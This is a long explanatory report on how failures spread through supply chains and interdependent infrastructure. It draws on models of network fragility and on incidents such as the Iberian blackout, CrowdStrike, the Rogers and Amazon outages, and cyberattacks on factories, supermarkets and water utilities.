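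Asahi reported that its domestic beer sales in October, the first full month of the disruption, were about 90% of the previous year's level, while soft-drink sales were about 60%. Beer may have held up better because Asahi concentrated on its main brands. A brewer can probably keep most of its sales with a handful of products, whereas soft drinks come in many more varieties. Asahi's customers also had good reason to be patient, whereas a hospital that needs a particular drug cannot accept the best-selling one instead.

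### How shortages spread through many tiers

A shop's stock can carry it through a disruption only if its suppliers are working again by the time the stock runs out, and they depend on suppliers of their own. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) modeled this dependence mathematically in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. Every product needs *m* different inputs, and the firm has *n* possible suppliers for each input. Each link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and it can fail for reasons ranging from strikes to misunderstandings about an order. A firm can produce if it has at least one working supplier for every input. The economists call the share of firms that can produce, *r*, the reliability of the network.

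The formula follows in a few steps. A given supplier can deliver only if it is producing and the link to it works, which has probability *xr*. All *n* suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. It needs all *m* inputs. In a very long chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so the same *r* must appear on both sides:

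*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

If each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, and links work 90% of the time (*x* = 0.9), about 97% of firms can produce (*r* ≈ 0.97). As *x* falls, *r* falls gently at first and reaches about 0.79 just above *x* = 0.844. Below that threshold, the only solution is *r* = 0, meaning that no firm can produce. Substituting *y* = *xr* turns the equation for positive *r* into *x* = 1 ÷ (*y*(2 − *y*)²). The smallest value of the right-hand side is 27/32, or about 0.844, so no positive *r* solves the equation when *x* is lower.

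The drop is sudden because failures in one tier make failures in the next more likely. At *x* = 0.85, each tier is a little less reliable than the one that supplies it, but the losses shrink from tier to tier and reliability settles at about 86%. At *x* = 0.84, the losses shrink for a while but never stop. Eventually so many suppliers are down that having two no longer offers much protection, and the losses start to grow again.

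The complete collapse requires a very large number of tiers. Applying the formula one tier at a time shows what happens in shorter chains.

| Chance that a link works | Firms producing after 3 tiers | After 10 tiers | After endless tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 90% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 82% | 42% | 0% |

With ten tiers, the most Ford had, the decline is steep but no longer abrupt. Crossing the threshold causes a drop of only a few percentage points, though a fall from 90% to 80% would still be disastrous. With three tiers, the same fall would be a temporary setback.

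Stocks reduce the drop further. If a link fails 20% of the time, but half of those failures end before the customer's stock runs out, the link in effect works 90% of the time. That moves the network from the bottom row of the table to the top. Stocks can also shorten the chain, since a firm with plenty of an input temporarily doesn't depend on its supplier's suppliers. Buyers can also improvise. If they can find a third supplier for each input, the threshold falls from 0.84 to about 0.65.

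The model fits cars better than groceries because it assumes inputs that a firm has to order specially from a few suppliers, such as aircraft engines. A supermarket can buy tinned tomatoes from almost any producer. The model also assumes that separate links fail independently, so extra suppliers would help less than the formula predicts if they all took orders through the same platform.

In Elliott and colleagues' model, each firm decides how much to spend on stronger links. For a range of costs and profits, these choices can leave the network at the threshold, where it copes well with a fire at one factory but collapses after a small shock that weakens every link. A planner acting for everyone would never choose that point. A firm that makes its own supply more secure also protects its customers, and their customers, but earns nothing for doing so. The utility that saved money by dropping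 its fallback had the same incentive.

### Jaguar Land Rover stops ordering

In the model, a missing part disrupts companies further down the supply chain, but much of the disruption at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) spread up the chain to its suppliers. Attackers hit the British carmaker on 31 August 2025, and The Independent's *Experts say Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack may be costliest in UK* reports that its UK factories stopped for five weeks from the following day. The factories normally make about 1,000 cars a day, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the stoppage meant roughly 25,000 fewer cars, assuming a five-day working week.

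Suppliers could still make seats and wiring, but JLR was no longer taking them. Many warned that they could fail unless production restarted soon or they received financial help. The MIT thesis *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* defines a firm's time to survive when demand stops as how long it can operate before it runs out of space for its goods. A small parts maker may run out of cash first. Nobody could speed up JLR's recovery, so the British government in effect tried to lengthen the suppliers' time to survive. It provided a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to support them, as Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports.

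The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that assesses cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) says the attack contributed to a 30% fall in British car production in October. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* notes that attacks of this scale usually spread through many organisations, whereas this one seems to have targeted only JLR; the others were affected because they did business with it.

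Asahi kept its beer moving with phones and paper, but these did not keep JLR's assembly lines going. This is probably because a brewer can sell one kind of beer for a month, while a car needs thousands of different parts and is useless to a customer without an essential one such as the steering wheel. JLR was also slow to restart, bringing plants back in phases from late September, and had still not returned to its earlier output when the Cyber Monitoring Centre published its estimate in October.

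### The freezers in Swedish shops

Supermarkets connect their freezers to the internet so that staff or a contractor can use software to check temperatures and change settings remotely, though the freezers can run without the connection.

On the night before 2 November 2026, somebody used such connections to set the fridges and freezers in several Swedish shops to 50°C. The chain ICA said it affected "a limited number" of its stores, and its rival Coop counted six, according to KSL's *Supermarket freezers in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks*. Staff at the ICA Kvantum shop in Sjöbo, in the south, closed for the morning and threw away the spoiled food. Christensen (2026), in *Svensk supermarked smider mad ud for op til en million svenske kroner*, put its value at up to a million kronor, or roughly $100,000. The ICA shop in nearby Hammenhög had no backup system either,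 but staff arrived early enough to get the equipment running again and save the chilled goods, according to Berggren (2026) in *50-grader varmt*. An Estonian refrigeration company dealt with an attack on one of its clients within minutes, and the shop suffered no significant damage.

Three weeks earlier, attackers had done the same in France on a much larger scale. Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the attack affected at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops. The attackers forced the freezers' automatic defrosting function, which melts frost off the coils, to run continuously.

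The French attack succeeded because the control pages of some refrigeration systems were open to the internet and had known flaws. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who confirmed the same weakness in the November attacks and said that many of the units were so old that no software fix existed. ICA told a Swedish newspaper that the affected shops had connections outside its central network. This is a point in favour of central control, because a shop that arranges its own remote access may escape a failure at head office but does without head office's security staff.

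In Belgium, technicians from one refrigeration company worked through the night to disconnect units from the network. Freezers can be protected this way, and the shop loses little besides remote monitoring. The professional hacker Linus Kvarnhammar advised shops that can't secure a connected freezer to buy a "dumb" analogue one (Berggren, 2026, *Frysarna i hackerattacken på Ica låg ute på internet*). An analogue freezer can't be hacked, but it also can't alert anyone if it breaks down overnight.

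The November attacks barely affected the overall food supply, and customers could still buy food at other shops nearby. Carrefour had trouble in 15 of its more than 700 Belgian shops. At Delhaize, a Belgian chain, deliveries ran normally, but several dozen shops had to limit their fresh and frozen ranges, presumably because they had nowhere cold to store the food. Joshi (2026) argues in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works* that an attack that merely destroys stock in good times could cut off access to food in a crisis. That seems plausible if the attackers reach most of the shops in a region at once.

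### Software that finds shortages

Software helps companies cope with problems that start outside their computer systems, such as a flood, a closed port or a bankrupt supplier. Such events are a large part of what goes wrong in supply chains. A grocer with paper records might not learn about a failed harvest until the lorry arrived half empty.

After a disruption, for example, Ford's system searches for the way to move existing stock, switch to other suppliers and choose which plants to idle that minimizes the company's losses. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of their direct suppliers' sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the end, while the software could track changes in risk daily.

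The best-known evidence from the pandemic is a forecast that Simchi-Levi and a colleague made in late February 2020. They used typical stock levels to estimate when companies would run out of parts, and predicted that thousands of factories in the United States and Europe would slow down or close by mid-March. *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), from Purdue University, which now employs Simchi-Levi, says that news reports from the week of 16 March confirmed the prediction. But Ford, General Motors and Fiat Chrysler agreed to close their American plants that week mainly because workers feared infection, so many of the factories that closed when predicted may still have had parts.

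A manager who had trusted the forecast would still have had about two weeks to look for other suppliers. Nobody seems to have measured how many shortages such warnings have prevented.

The same tools can also lead companies to hold smaller stocks. Simchi-Levi and colleagues recommend looking for suppliers with a very long time to survive, because the stock that protects against their failure may be wasteful and Ford could save money by cutting it. That is sound advice for a flood at one supplier's factory. But a calculation that removes one supplier at a time will count a warehouse full of spare parts as waste, even if those parts would keep the plant running when its own ordering system fails. Ford's model can handle several disruptions at once, so its planners could test for this by removing every supplier that takes orders electronically. They would also need to keep the results somewhere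 they could read them without the system.

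## How one failure spreads to other services

If a grocer's suppliers all take orders through the same platform, an outage there can cut off all of them at once, which is a common-mode failure. A cascade happens when a failure in one service causes failures in others that depend on it, such as when a power cut stops a dairy and a cheese maker then runs out of milk.

A common-mode failure needs a backup that doesn't share the weakness, while stored supplies or a battery often help against a cascade because they give people time to fix the original fault.

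One event can involve both a cascading failure and a common-mode failure. When a long power cut drains the batteries in a city's phone masts, the failure cascades from power to telecoms. It is also a common-mode failure among the masts, because they all relied on the same grid. A household that keeps phones on two networks as a precaution may therefore lose both at about the same time.

### Four kinds of interdependency

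Engineers say that one service depends on another if it needs something from it, and that the two are interdependent if each needs the other. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, divided these links into four kinds:

- **Physical:** one service needs the material output of another. A waterworks needs electricity, and many power stations need cooling water.
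- **Cyber:** one service needs information that arrives over another's network. When the Galaxy 4 satellite failed in 1998, most pagers in the United States went silent, including those of doctors on call.
- **Geographic:** two services are close enough for one local event to damage both. In July 2001 a freight train derailed and burned in a tunnel under Baltimore. The accident damaged fibre-optic cables in the tunnel, and a water main above it broke.
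- **Logical:** the link works some other way, usually through rules, prices or people's decisions. In California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, the state capped what big utilities could charge customers while wholesale prices soared. The utilities ran out of credit to buy electricity, and customers had blackouts although no storm had damaged the wires.

A geographic link is a common-mode weakness, since the cable and the water main did not need each other. Logical links are the easiest to miss because diagrams of pipes and wires don't show them. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, noted that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links.

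### The loop between power and telecoms

Grid operators send commands to substations over communication networks, and the routers and phone masts in those networks run on grid power. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) uses this mutual dependence as its main example. Batteries keep the networks running for a while after a power cut. A mast may have enough battery for a few hours, sometimes with a generator as well, and the grid operator tries to restore power before these run out.

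Backup batteries at phone masts matter to the grid as well as to callers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after a blackout, crews have to visit 60 substations and switch them on by hand. With working phones they restart ten an hour. Without phones they have to drive back for instructions and manage only five. If the phones last *B* hours, the crews restart 10*B* substations in that time and need another (60 − 10*B*) ÷ 5 hours for the rest, which makes 12 − *B* hours in total. The blackout therefore lasts 11 hours with one hour of battery and eight hours with four. Beyond six hours, extra battery makes no difference because the crews have already finished. A real restart should go somewhat better, since masts get their power back while the crews are working.

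High voltage brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many of them had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and set off more. Generators supplying 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that. Both countries' automatic systems cut off customers to try to save the rest of the grid, but this could not stop the excess voltage.

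The collapse took about half a minute. It was a cascade, but the generators also shared weaknesses. Spanish wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage changes, and many generators had unsuitable protection settings.

The phone networks failed more slowly. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) used signal data from Ookla, a company that measures network performance, to estimate the share of people in Portugal with no mobile service. It rose from below 0.1% before the blackout to above 10% within two hours and more than a third that evening. Some operators' networks performed much better than others.

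| Operator | Highest share of users without service | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| DIGI | More than 90% | Reached within four hours, and lasted more than a day |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Reached by 19:30, and below 5% by midnight |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | Reached early, and lasted until the power returned |
| MEO | Just over 16% | Reached six to eight hours after the power failed |

Kehoe credits MEO's result to larger and more widespread batteries. DIGI had a newer network with many cramped rooftop sites. It probably also lost central equipment in Lisbon, and masts with full batteries could not have made up for that loss. All four operators switched off 5G to save power. At the same time, their traffic surged because people who had lost their home internet used their phones instead.

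In Spain, small mobile-network sites began to fail within 30 minutes, according to Ookla figures published by the GSMA, the mobile industry's association. After two hours, about 12% of the worst-hit operator's users had no service.

Generators should have lasted longer than batteries, but they needed fuel. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to network engineers, Beck Peccoz (2025) described how the traffic lights failed, jams filled the roads and petrol stations could not pump. Tanker lorries then could not refill, and generator tanks ran down. An engineer who had checked only the generator's connection to the grid would have missed its dependence on roads and petrol stations.

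Telecoms failures also delayed the restoration of power, according to the Spanish government's inquiry, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*. Several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after the voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers, so crews had to drive there. Control rooms then had difficulty reaching the crews, and in at least one case the national grid operator had difficulty reaching a distribution company's control room.

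Some power stations that were supposed to start without outside electricity also delayed the restart, because they could not start stably and had to wait for power from another part of the grid. About half of Spanish demand had power again by 23:32, and 99.95% by 07:00 the next morning. The loop clearly slowed the restart, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from it and how much from the failed power stations.

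### What else the blackout stopped

Ambulance services had several of these failures at once. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues found in *Blackout in Spain* (2025) that none of Spain's emergency medical services had a plan for a blackout. In some areas, calls to 112, the emergency number, did not connect. Some services still had old analogue radios that would have worked, but staff rarely used them and so were often unfamiliar with them. At least one patient died when a home ventilator lost power. Hospitals did better, and many used generators to keep their diagnostic equipment and patient records running.

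Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. The true number is probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared recorded deaths with the number expected from earlier years, the weather and other factors. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147, but its interval included zero.

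Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One possible reason is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Counts of deaths from all causes also don't show which failure caused a death, so we can't tell from them how many people would have lived if the phones had kept working.

The core of the internet held up much better than people's access to it. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at the peninsula's four largest exchange points, where networks exchange data, fell by 33% to 70% within minutes but never stopped. Data centres and central routers had batteries and generators, while most homes had neither. emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out* adds that international traffic passing through the region was among the most resilient, while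 business and gaming traffic almost disappeared.

Hours later, diesel generators began to fail at one large data centre. Hohlfeld and colleagues found that this disturbed global traffic routing more than the power loss across two countries had.

Since the 2025 blackout, Spain has decreed that larger mobile companies must be able to serve half the population on backup power within one year and three quarters within three years, according to Slashdot, citing Reuters. Control centres whose failure could affect the whole country must be able to run on backup power for at least 24 hours, which is longer than most of Spain waited for electricity to return in 2025.

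### A model of two networks that bring each other down

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows how destructive a loop like this could be in theory. It appeared in *Nature* in 2010 and became the starting point for much of the later research.

The model has two networks of equal size, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Within each network, random links join the nodes, with an average of *k* links per node. Each power station is paired with a different computer. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

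Suppose an accident destroys some power stations. Their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop working and take down their own power stations, which breaks up the power network further. This cycle repeats until no more stations or computers are cut off, or none are left.

Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the accident and *P* the share still working at the end. A node has to pass three tests to be among the survivors:

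1. The accident must have spared it and its partner, which has probability *p*.
2. It needs at least one link to a surviving node in its own network. It has *kP* such links on average, and because the links are random, the chance of having none is *e*^(−*kP*). It therefore passes with probability 1 − *e*^(−*kP*).
3. Its partner needs a link to a survivor in the other network, which has the same probability.

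Multiplying the three gives

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kP*))²

A single network has no partner to worry about, so the square disappears. With four links per node, the two formulas give these results:

| Nodes lost in the accident | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The threshold is calculated in much the same way as the one for supply networks. Writing *y* for *kP* turns the equation into *kp* = *y* ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*y*))². The right-hand side is at least 2.4554, so if *p* is below 2.4554 ÷ *k*, the only solution is that nothing works. A single network reaches that point only when *p* falls below 1 ÷ *k*. With *k* = 4, the pair collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, while a single network can lose 75%.

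A single network shrinks gradually towards zero as damage increases, but the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold. With slightly more damage, it has none. An operator watching the number of working nodes would get little warning of the collapse.

Hubs, the nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when failures are random. In the paired model, they make the damage worse, because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links and fails when that partner does.

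*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version of the model in which some nodes can work without a partner, such as computers with an emergency power supply. When enough nodes are independent, the network declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. In Portugal, MEO's phone network lost service slowly and partially, while DIGI's lost nearly all service within hours. These outcomes only roughly match the model, because a battery makes a mast independent only until it runs out.

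### What the model leaves out

In the model, a failure spreads only to neighbours and partners, but when a real power line fails, its current immediately takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Control room operators can also use the communication network to detect the overload and cut some demand before more lines fail. The model leaves out this benefit, so it can only show that connecting the two networks does harm.

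In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), a preprint of a paper published in 2017, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues tested whether adding power flows changed the answer. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of nearly the same shape. They varied how many grid nodes had a communication link and, for each setting, ran a thousand trials in which they knocked out random nodes, typically 5% of them.

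Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of the connection between the power grid and its communication network. In the first, the communication nodes had perfect backup power. In the second, a communication node could fail when its area lost electricity, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that had gone unserved. More links made the grid more robust in both versions. In the third, a grid node shut down immediately if its communication node failed, and more links made the grid less robust, as Buldyrev and colleagues' model would predict. Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic because the industry designs its equipment to avoid such shutdowns.

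Without a communication network, the Polish grid was more fragile in the power-flow model than in a simple model of contagion, although it failed more gradually.

In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) also argue that studies of these failures must account for power flows. Their control method first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redirects power so that the remaining communication nodes have enough and no line overloads. In many of their simulations, the method saved nearly as much of the grid as possible.

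The Iberian blackout fits neither account well. Losing telecoms did not cause the collapse, so it is poor evidence for the kind of back-and-forth cascade that Buldyrev and colleagues describe. In Korkali and colleagues' simulation, the control room that helps the grid takes readings once a minute, but the Iberian grid collapsed in about half that time. Their equations also assume that voltage stays at its normal level, so they could not have reproduced a collapse caused by high voltage. They also leave out the restart, which is when the feedback loop between power and telecoms did its damage in Spain.

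Whether more connection helps probably depends on what equipment does when it loses contact. The wastewater plant's controller went dormant when its commands stopped, like the version that Korkali and colleagues call unrealistic. The Midwestern water utility falls back on known pressure values, so it can benefit from a network without depending on it from minute to minute.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon

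Services that aren't physically connected can still fail together if they run the same software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update for a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. The program tried to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

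CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers were crashing every time they started, so many could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after typing a long recovery key for an encrypted disk. It took about ten days to get 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it lost track of where its crews were, while most other American airlines recovered much sooner.

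A spare Windows computer was little use if it also ran CrowdStrike's security program. Geer sees the same weakness in identical servers. Macs, Linux computers and Windows computers without the program were unaffected. The fallbacks that worked didn't use the same software. Some Indian airports issued handwritten boarding passes, and family doctors in England whose appointment and records system had failed used paper notes and wrote prescriptions by hand.

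The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began when software deleted the addresses that other programs used to find DynamoDB, a database service. Amazon rents computing to other companies, and the fault occurred in its northern Virginia data centres, which are among its most heavily used. Software there maintains the directory of DynamoDB's addresses automatically, and two copies of it got out of sync. One replaced a newer set of addresses with an old set, which the other then deleted during a routine cleanup. Programs could no longer find the database, although it was still running.

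Engineers repaired the directory by hand, and the database was working normally again after about three hours. By then the failure had spread to other systems within Amazon. The system that starts new virtual computers relied on the database to keep track of its physical machines. When the database came back, the system had more machines to catch up with than it could handle. New virtual computers did not start normally again until about 14 hours after the first fault.

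Banks, messaging apps, games and doorbell cameras had trouble, including some in Britain, thousands of miles from Virginia. Virtual computers that were already running generally continued, so a company that needed neither the database nor any new machines might have noticed little. Companies that kept a working copy of their service in another region could switch to it, though this had limits because some of Amazon's worldwide functions also relied on Virginia.

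Owners of one brand of internet-connected bed could not change its temperature or lower its raised end. The manufacturer then made it possible to control the bed directly from a nearby phone. A supermarket freezer that needs the internet only for monitoring can already keep food cold without a connection.

### Canada without Rogers

Early on 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, were upgrading the core of its network when they removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The excess information overwhelmed the routers. Mobile phones, home internet, landlines and business connections all ran through the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted about 26 hours, and longer for some customers.

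Rogers also relied on its own network to repair that network. Its staff used Rogers phones and internet to talk to one another, and their remote access to the routers relied on the failed network. They had to get SIM cards from competitors and send people to sites before they could work out what was wrong. Renting a separate connection for repairs from another company would have cost very little compared with a day without service.

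The fallback for emergency calls often did not work. A mobile phone without a signal from its own company can normally call 911 through a competitor's mast. But Rogers' masts still had power and kept broadcasting, so many phones stayed connected to them and never searched for another network. For 911 calls, it would have been safer if the masts had shut down completely.

The outage also stopped debit payments across the country, because Interac, which runs Canada's debit network, relied on Rogers. Even shops and customers who had never bought anything from Rogers could not use debit cards. Cash still worked, as did credit cards in shops that connected through another company. Interac later said it would add a second network supplier. This protects it from another Rogers outage, provided that the new supplier doesn't rent lines from Rogers or run its cables through the same tunnel.

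## What happened when services lost their networks

Rogers' customers got their network back after about a day and could pay with cash in the meantime. Other services have gone without their networks or controls for anywhere from 90 minutes to several months. For each, it is useful to ask what the service lost, what kept running and how, how much of the normal output that was, how long it lasted, and who was harmed.

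Customers may get their service back well before the operator gets its normal controls back, so the two recovery times need to be given separately. In Ukraine, the gap between them was very large.

### Ukraine restores its power by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen passwords to get into the control software of three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company in the west of the country, an operator watched the cursor on his screen move without his input as the intruders opened one breaker after another.

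The intruders also tried to make the damage hard to undo. They wiped control-room computers, overwrote the software in the devices that pass commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report outages. But the breakers still worked, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Everyone had power again within about six hours.

The companies took far longer to recover their controls. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the attack, and that staff were operating breakers by hand. Customers got essentially all of their electricity during those months, but they probably waited longer for repairs, because staff had to drive out to faults that an operator could once have dealt with from a desk.

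Manual operation could continue for that long partly because a breaker, once closed, stays closed and carries current until there is a fault or planned work. A distribution grid run by hand therefore needs far fewer visits than a network of pumping stations, at least until a storm brings down lines in many places at once.

A second attack cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, and staff again restored it by hand, in a little over an hour. Experts told Zetter that some American utilities might have done worse because their equipment had no manual backup. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

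### Norsk Hydro makes aluminium on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Staff arrived to find paper notices telling them not to connect their computers to the network. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups, with help from Microsoft and others.

Some parts of the company barely slowed down, while others almost stopped. The smelters, which make raw aluminium, kept up nearly normal production with more manual work. This mattered because if a smelter loses power or control for more than a few hours, the molten metal can freeze in its pots. The division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half of normal output in the first days. After a week, most of it was back to 70–80% of normal, but the unit that makes window and façade systems was still producing almost nothing.

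The difference probably comes from how much information each plant needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every day. A shaping plant pushes hot metal through a die cut for one customer's order, so workers who can run the press still need to know which die and alloy to use, what length to cut and where to send the result. Made-to-measure windows require even more information. Asahi similarly sold most of its usual volume of beer but far less of its more varied soft drinks.

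Former employees came out of retirement to help, because they remembered how to run a plant on paper. Hydro put the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $70 million. The harm fell mainly on the company and on customers who waited for parts. Hydro had advantages that a whole country would not have. Its banks, hauliers and phone companies were working normally, and it could use Facebook to tell the public what had happened while its website was down.

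### The attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, attackers began taking control of small industrial controllers, most of them old and simple, at water utilities across the United States. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) names two models, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and says that the attackers reached them directly over the internet. The attackers changed each controller's network address so that the utility's supervisory software could no longer find it, and set a new password so that staff could not log in to change the address back.

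If a controller only reported readings, operators could no longer monitor the tank or pump, but it kept working as before. If the controller ran equipment, the equipment could stop or malfunction. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health concern because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the control program at several of its sites, which is harder to notice than a locked screen. According to the FBI and EPA, the extent of the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.

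Many of these controllers were connected through cellular modems, which let a rural utility monitor a well 30 miles away. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, warned that operators, vendors or contractors might have installed unrecorded modems, so even well-run utilities should check for them. Contractors had also given several victims similar network set-ups, so an attacker who had worked out how to get into one town's system could get into the next with little extra effort. This makes it a common-mode failure, even though the towns' pipes are not connected.

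#### Braham and Clayton County

The attack in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,800 people, affected a pump at the treatment plant. According to the mayor, public works staff isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes (Noyes, 2026, *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*). Nobody in the town lost water, because its water tower holds about two days' supply (ASIS International, *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*).

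Braham's time to survive was therefore about 48 hours, and its time to recover was an hour and a half. Recovery could have taken 30 times as long without interrupting the water supply. The crew's main achievement was restoring the automation quickly, although Noyes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, treats those 90 minutes as a benchmark for a utility's ability to run by hand. The episode is good evidence for keeping a clean backup and a full tower, but much weaker evidence about whether Braham could have run its plant by hand for a week.

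Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, and two utilities in New Jersey switched to manual operation. The New Jersey utilities had no disruption to service, according to Jones (2026) in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that workers at several other places also had to run pumps and valves manually after losing remote access.

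The largest known disruption was in Clayton County, outside Atlanta. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes how a pump station failed in the middle of the night and water pressure dropped. The water authority told its customers, nearly 300,000 by Straight Arrow's count, to boil their water. It restored normal operation within hours.

News reports used the word "outage" for different things. OPB mentions outages in New Jersey and Michigan, but New Jersey's water kept flowing, and the Michigan State Police told ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) that all of that state's systems "continued to operate safely". The outages in those states mostly affected the controls. Across the country, officials had no evidence that anyone's drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security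 in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The known harm was flooding, widespread boiling of water and very long shifts for workers. CISA refers to "sustained manual operations" but doesn't say how many utilities this involved or for how long.

#### How the count grew

Minnesota was hit first, with attacks on more than 30 community systems. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Tom's Hardware's *Iran suspected of conducting cyberattacks on US water suppliers in 45 municipalities* counted 45 places, mostly small towns, in seven states. By 4 August, several sources had told ABC News of possible intrusions in at least 12 states.

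Later counts measured different things, so they can't simply be read as one rising trend. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, drew on press reports and CSIS's own analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) took a breakdown from that study, with 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. These add up to 51 attacks in five states, so the breakdown must leave out whatever happened in the other seven or more states.

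The first federal count of targeted systems came on 21 August (Paganini 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as having observed malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in July. A targeted system may keep working, so this does not mean that 100 towns had trouble with their water. By October an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, was referring to attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states (Greig 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The coalition was arguing for stricter federal rules at the time, so the federal figure of "over 100" is safer to use.

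Noyes puts the number of small water systems in the United States at roughly 50,000, so 100 of them would be one in 500, and even hundreds would be a small share. An affected town could still call its contractor, its state government or the FBI and expect an answer.

Nobody has established who was responsible. Unnamed American officials suspected groups linked to Iran, with which the United States was at war, but said somebody might be impersonating such groups. President Trump said he did not believe Iran had done it.

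### A British power plant that did stop

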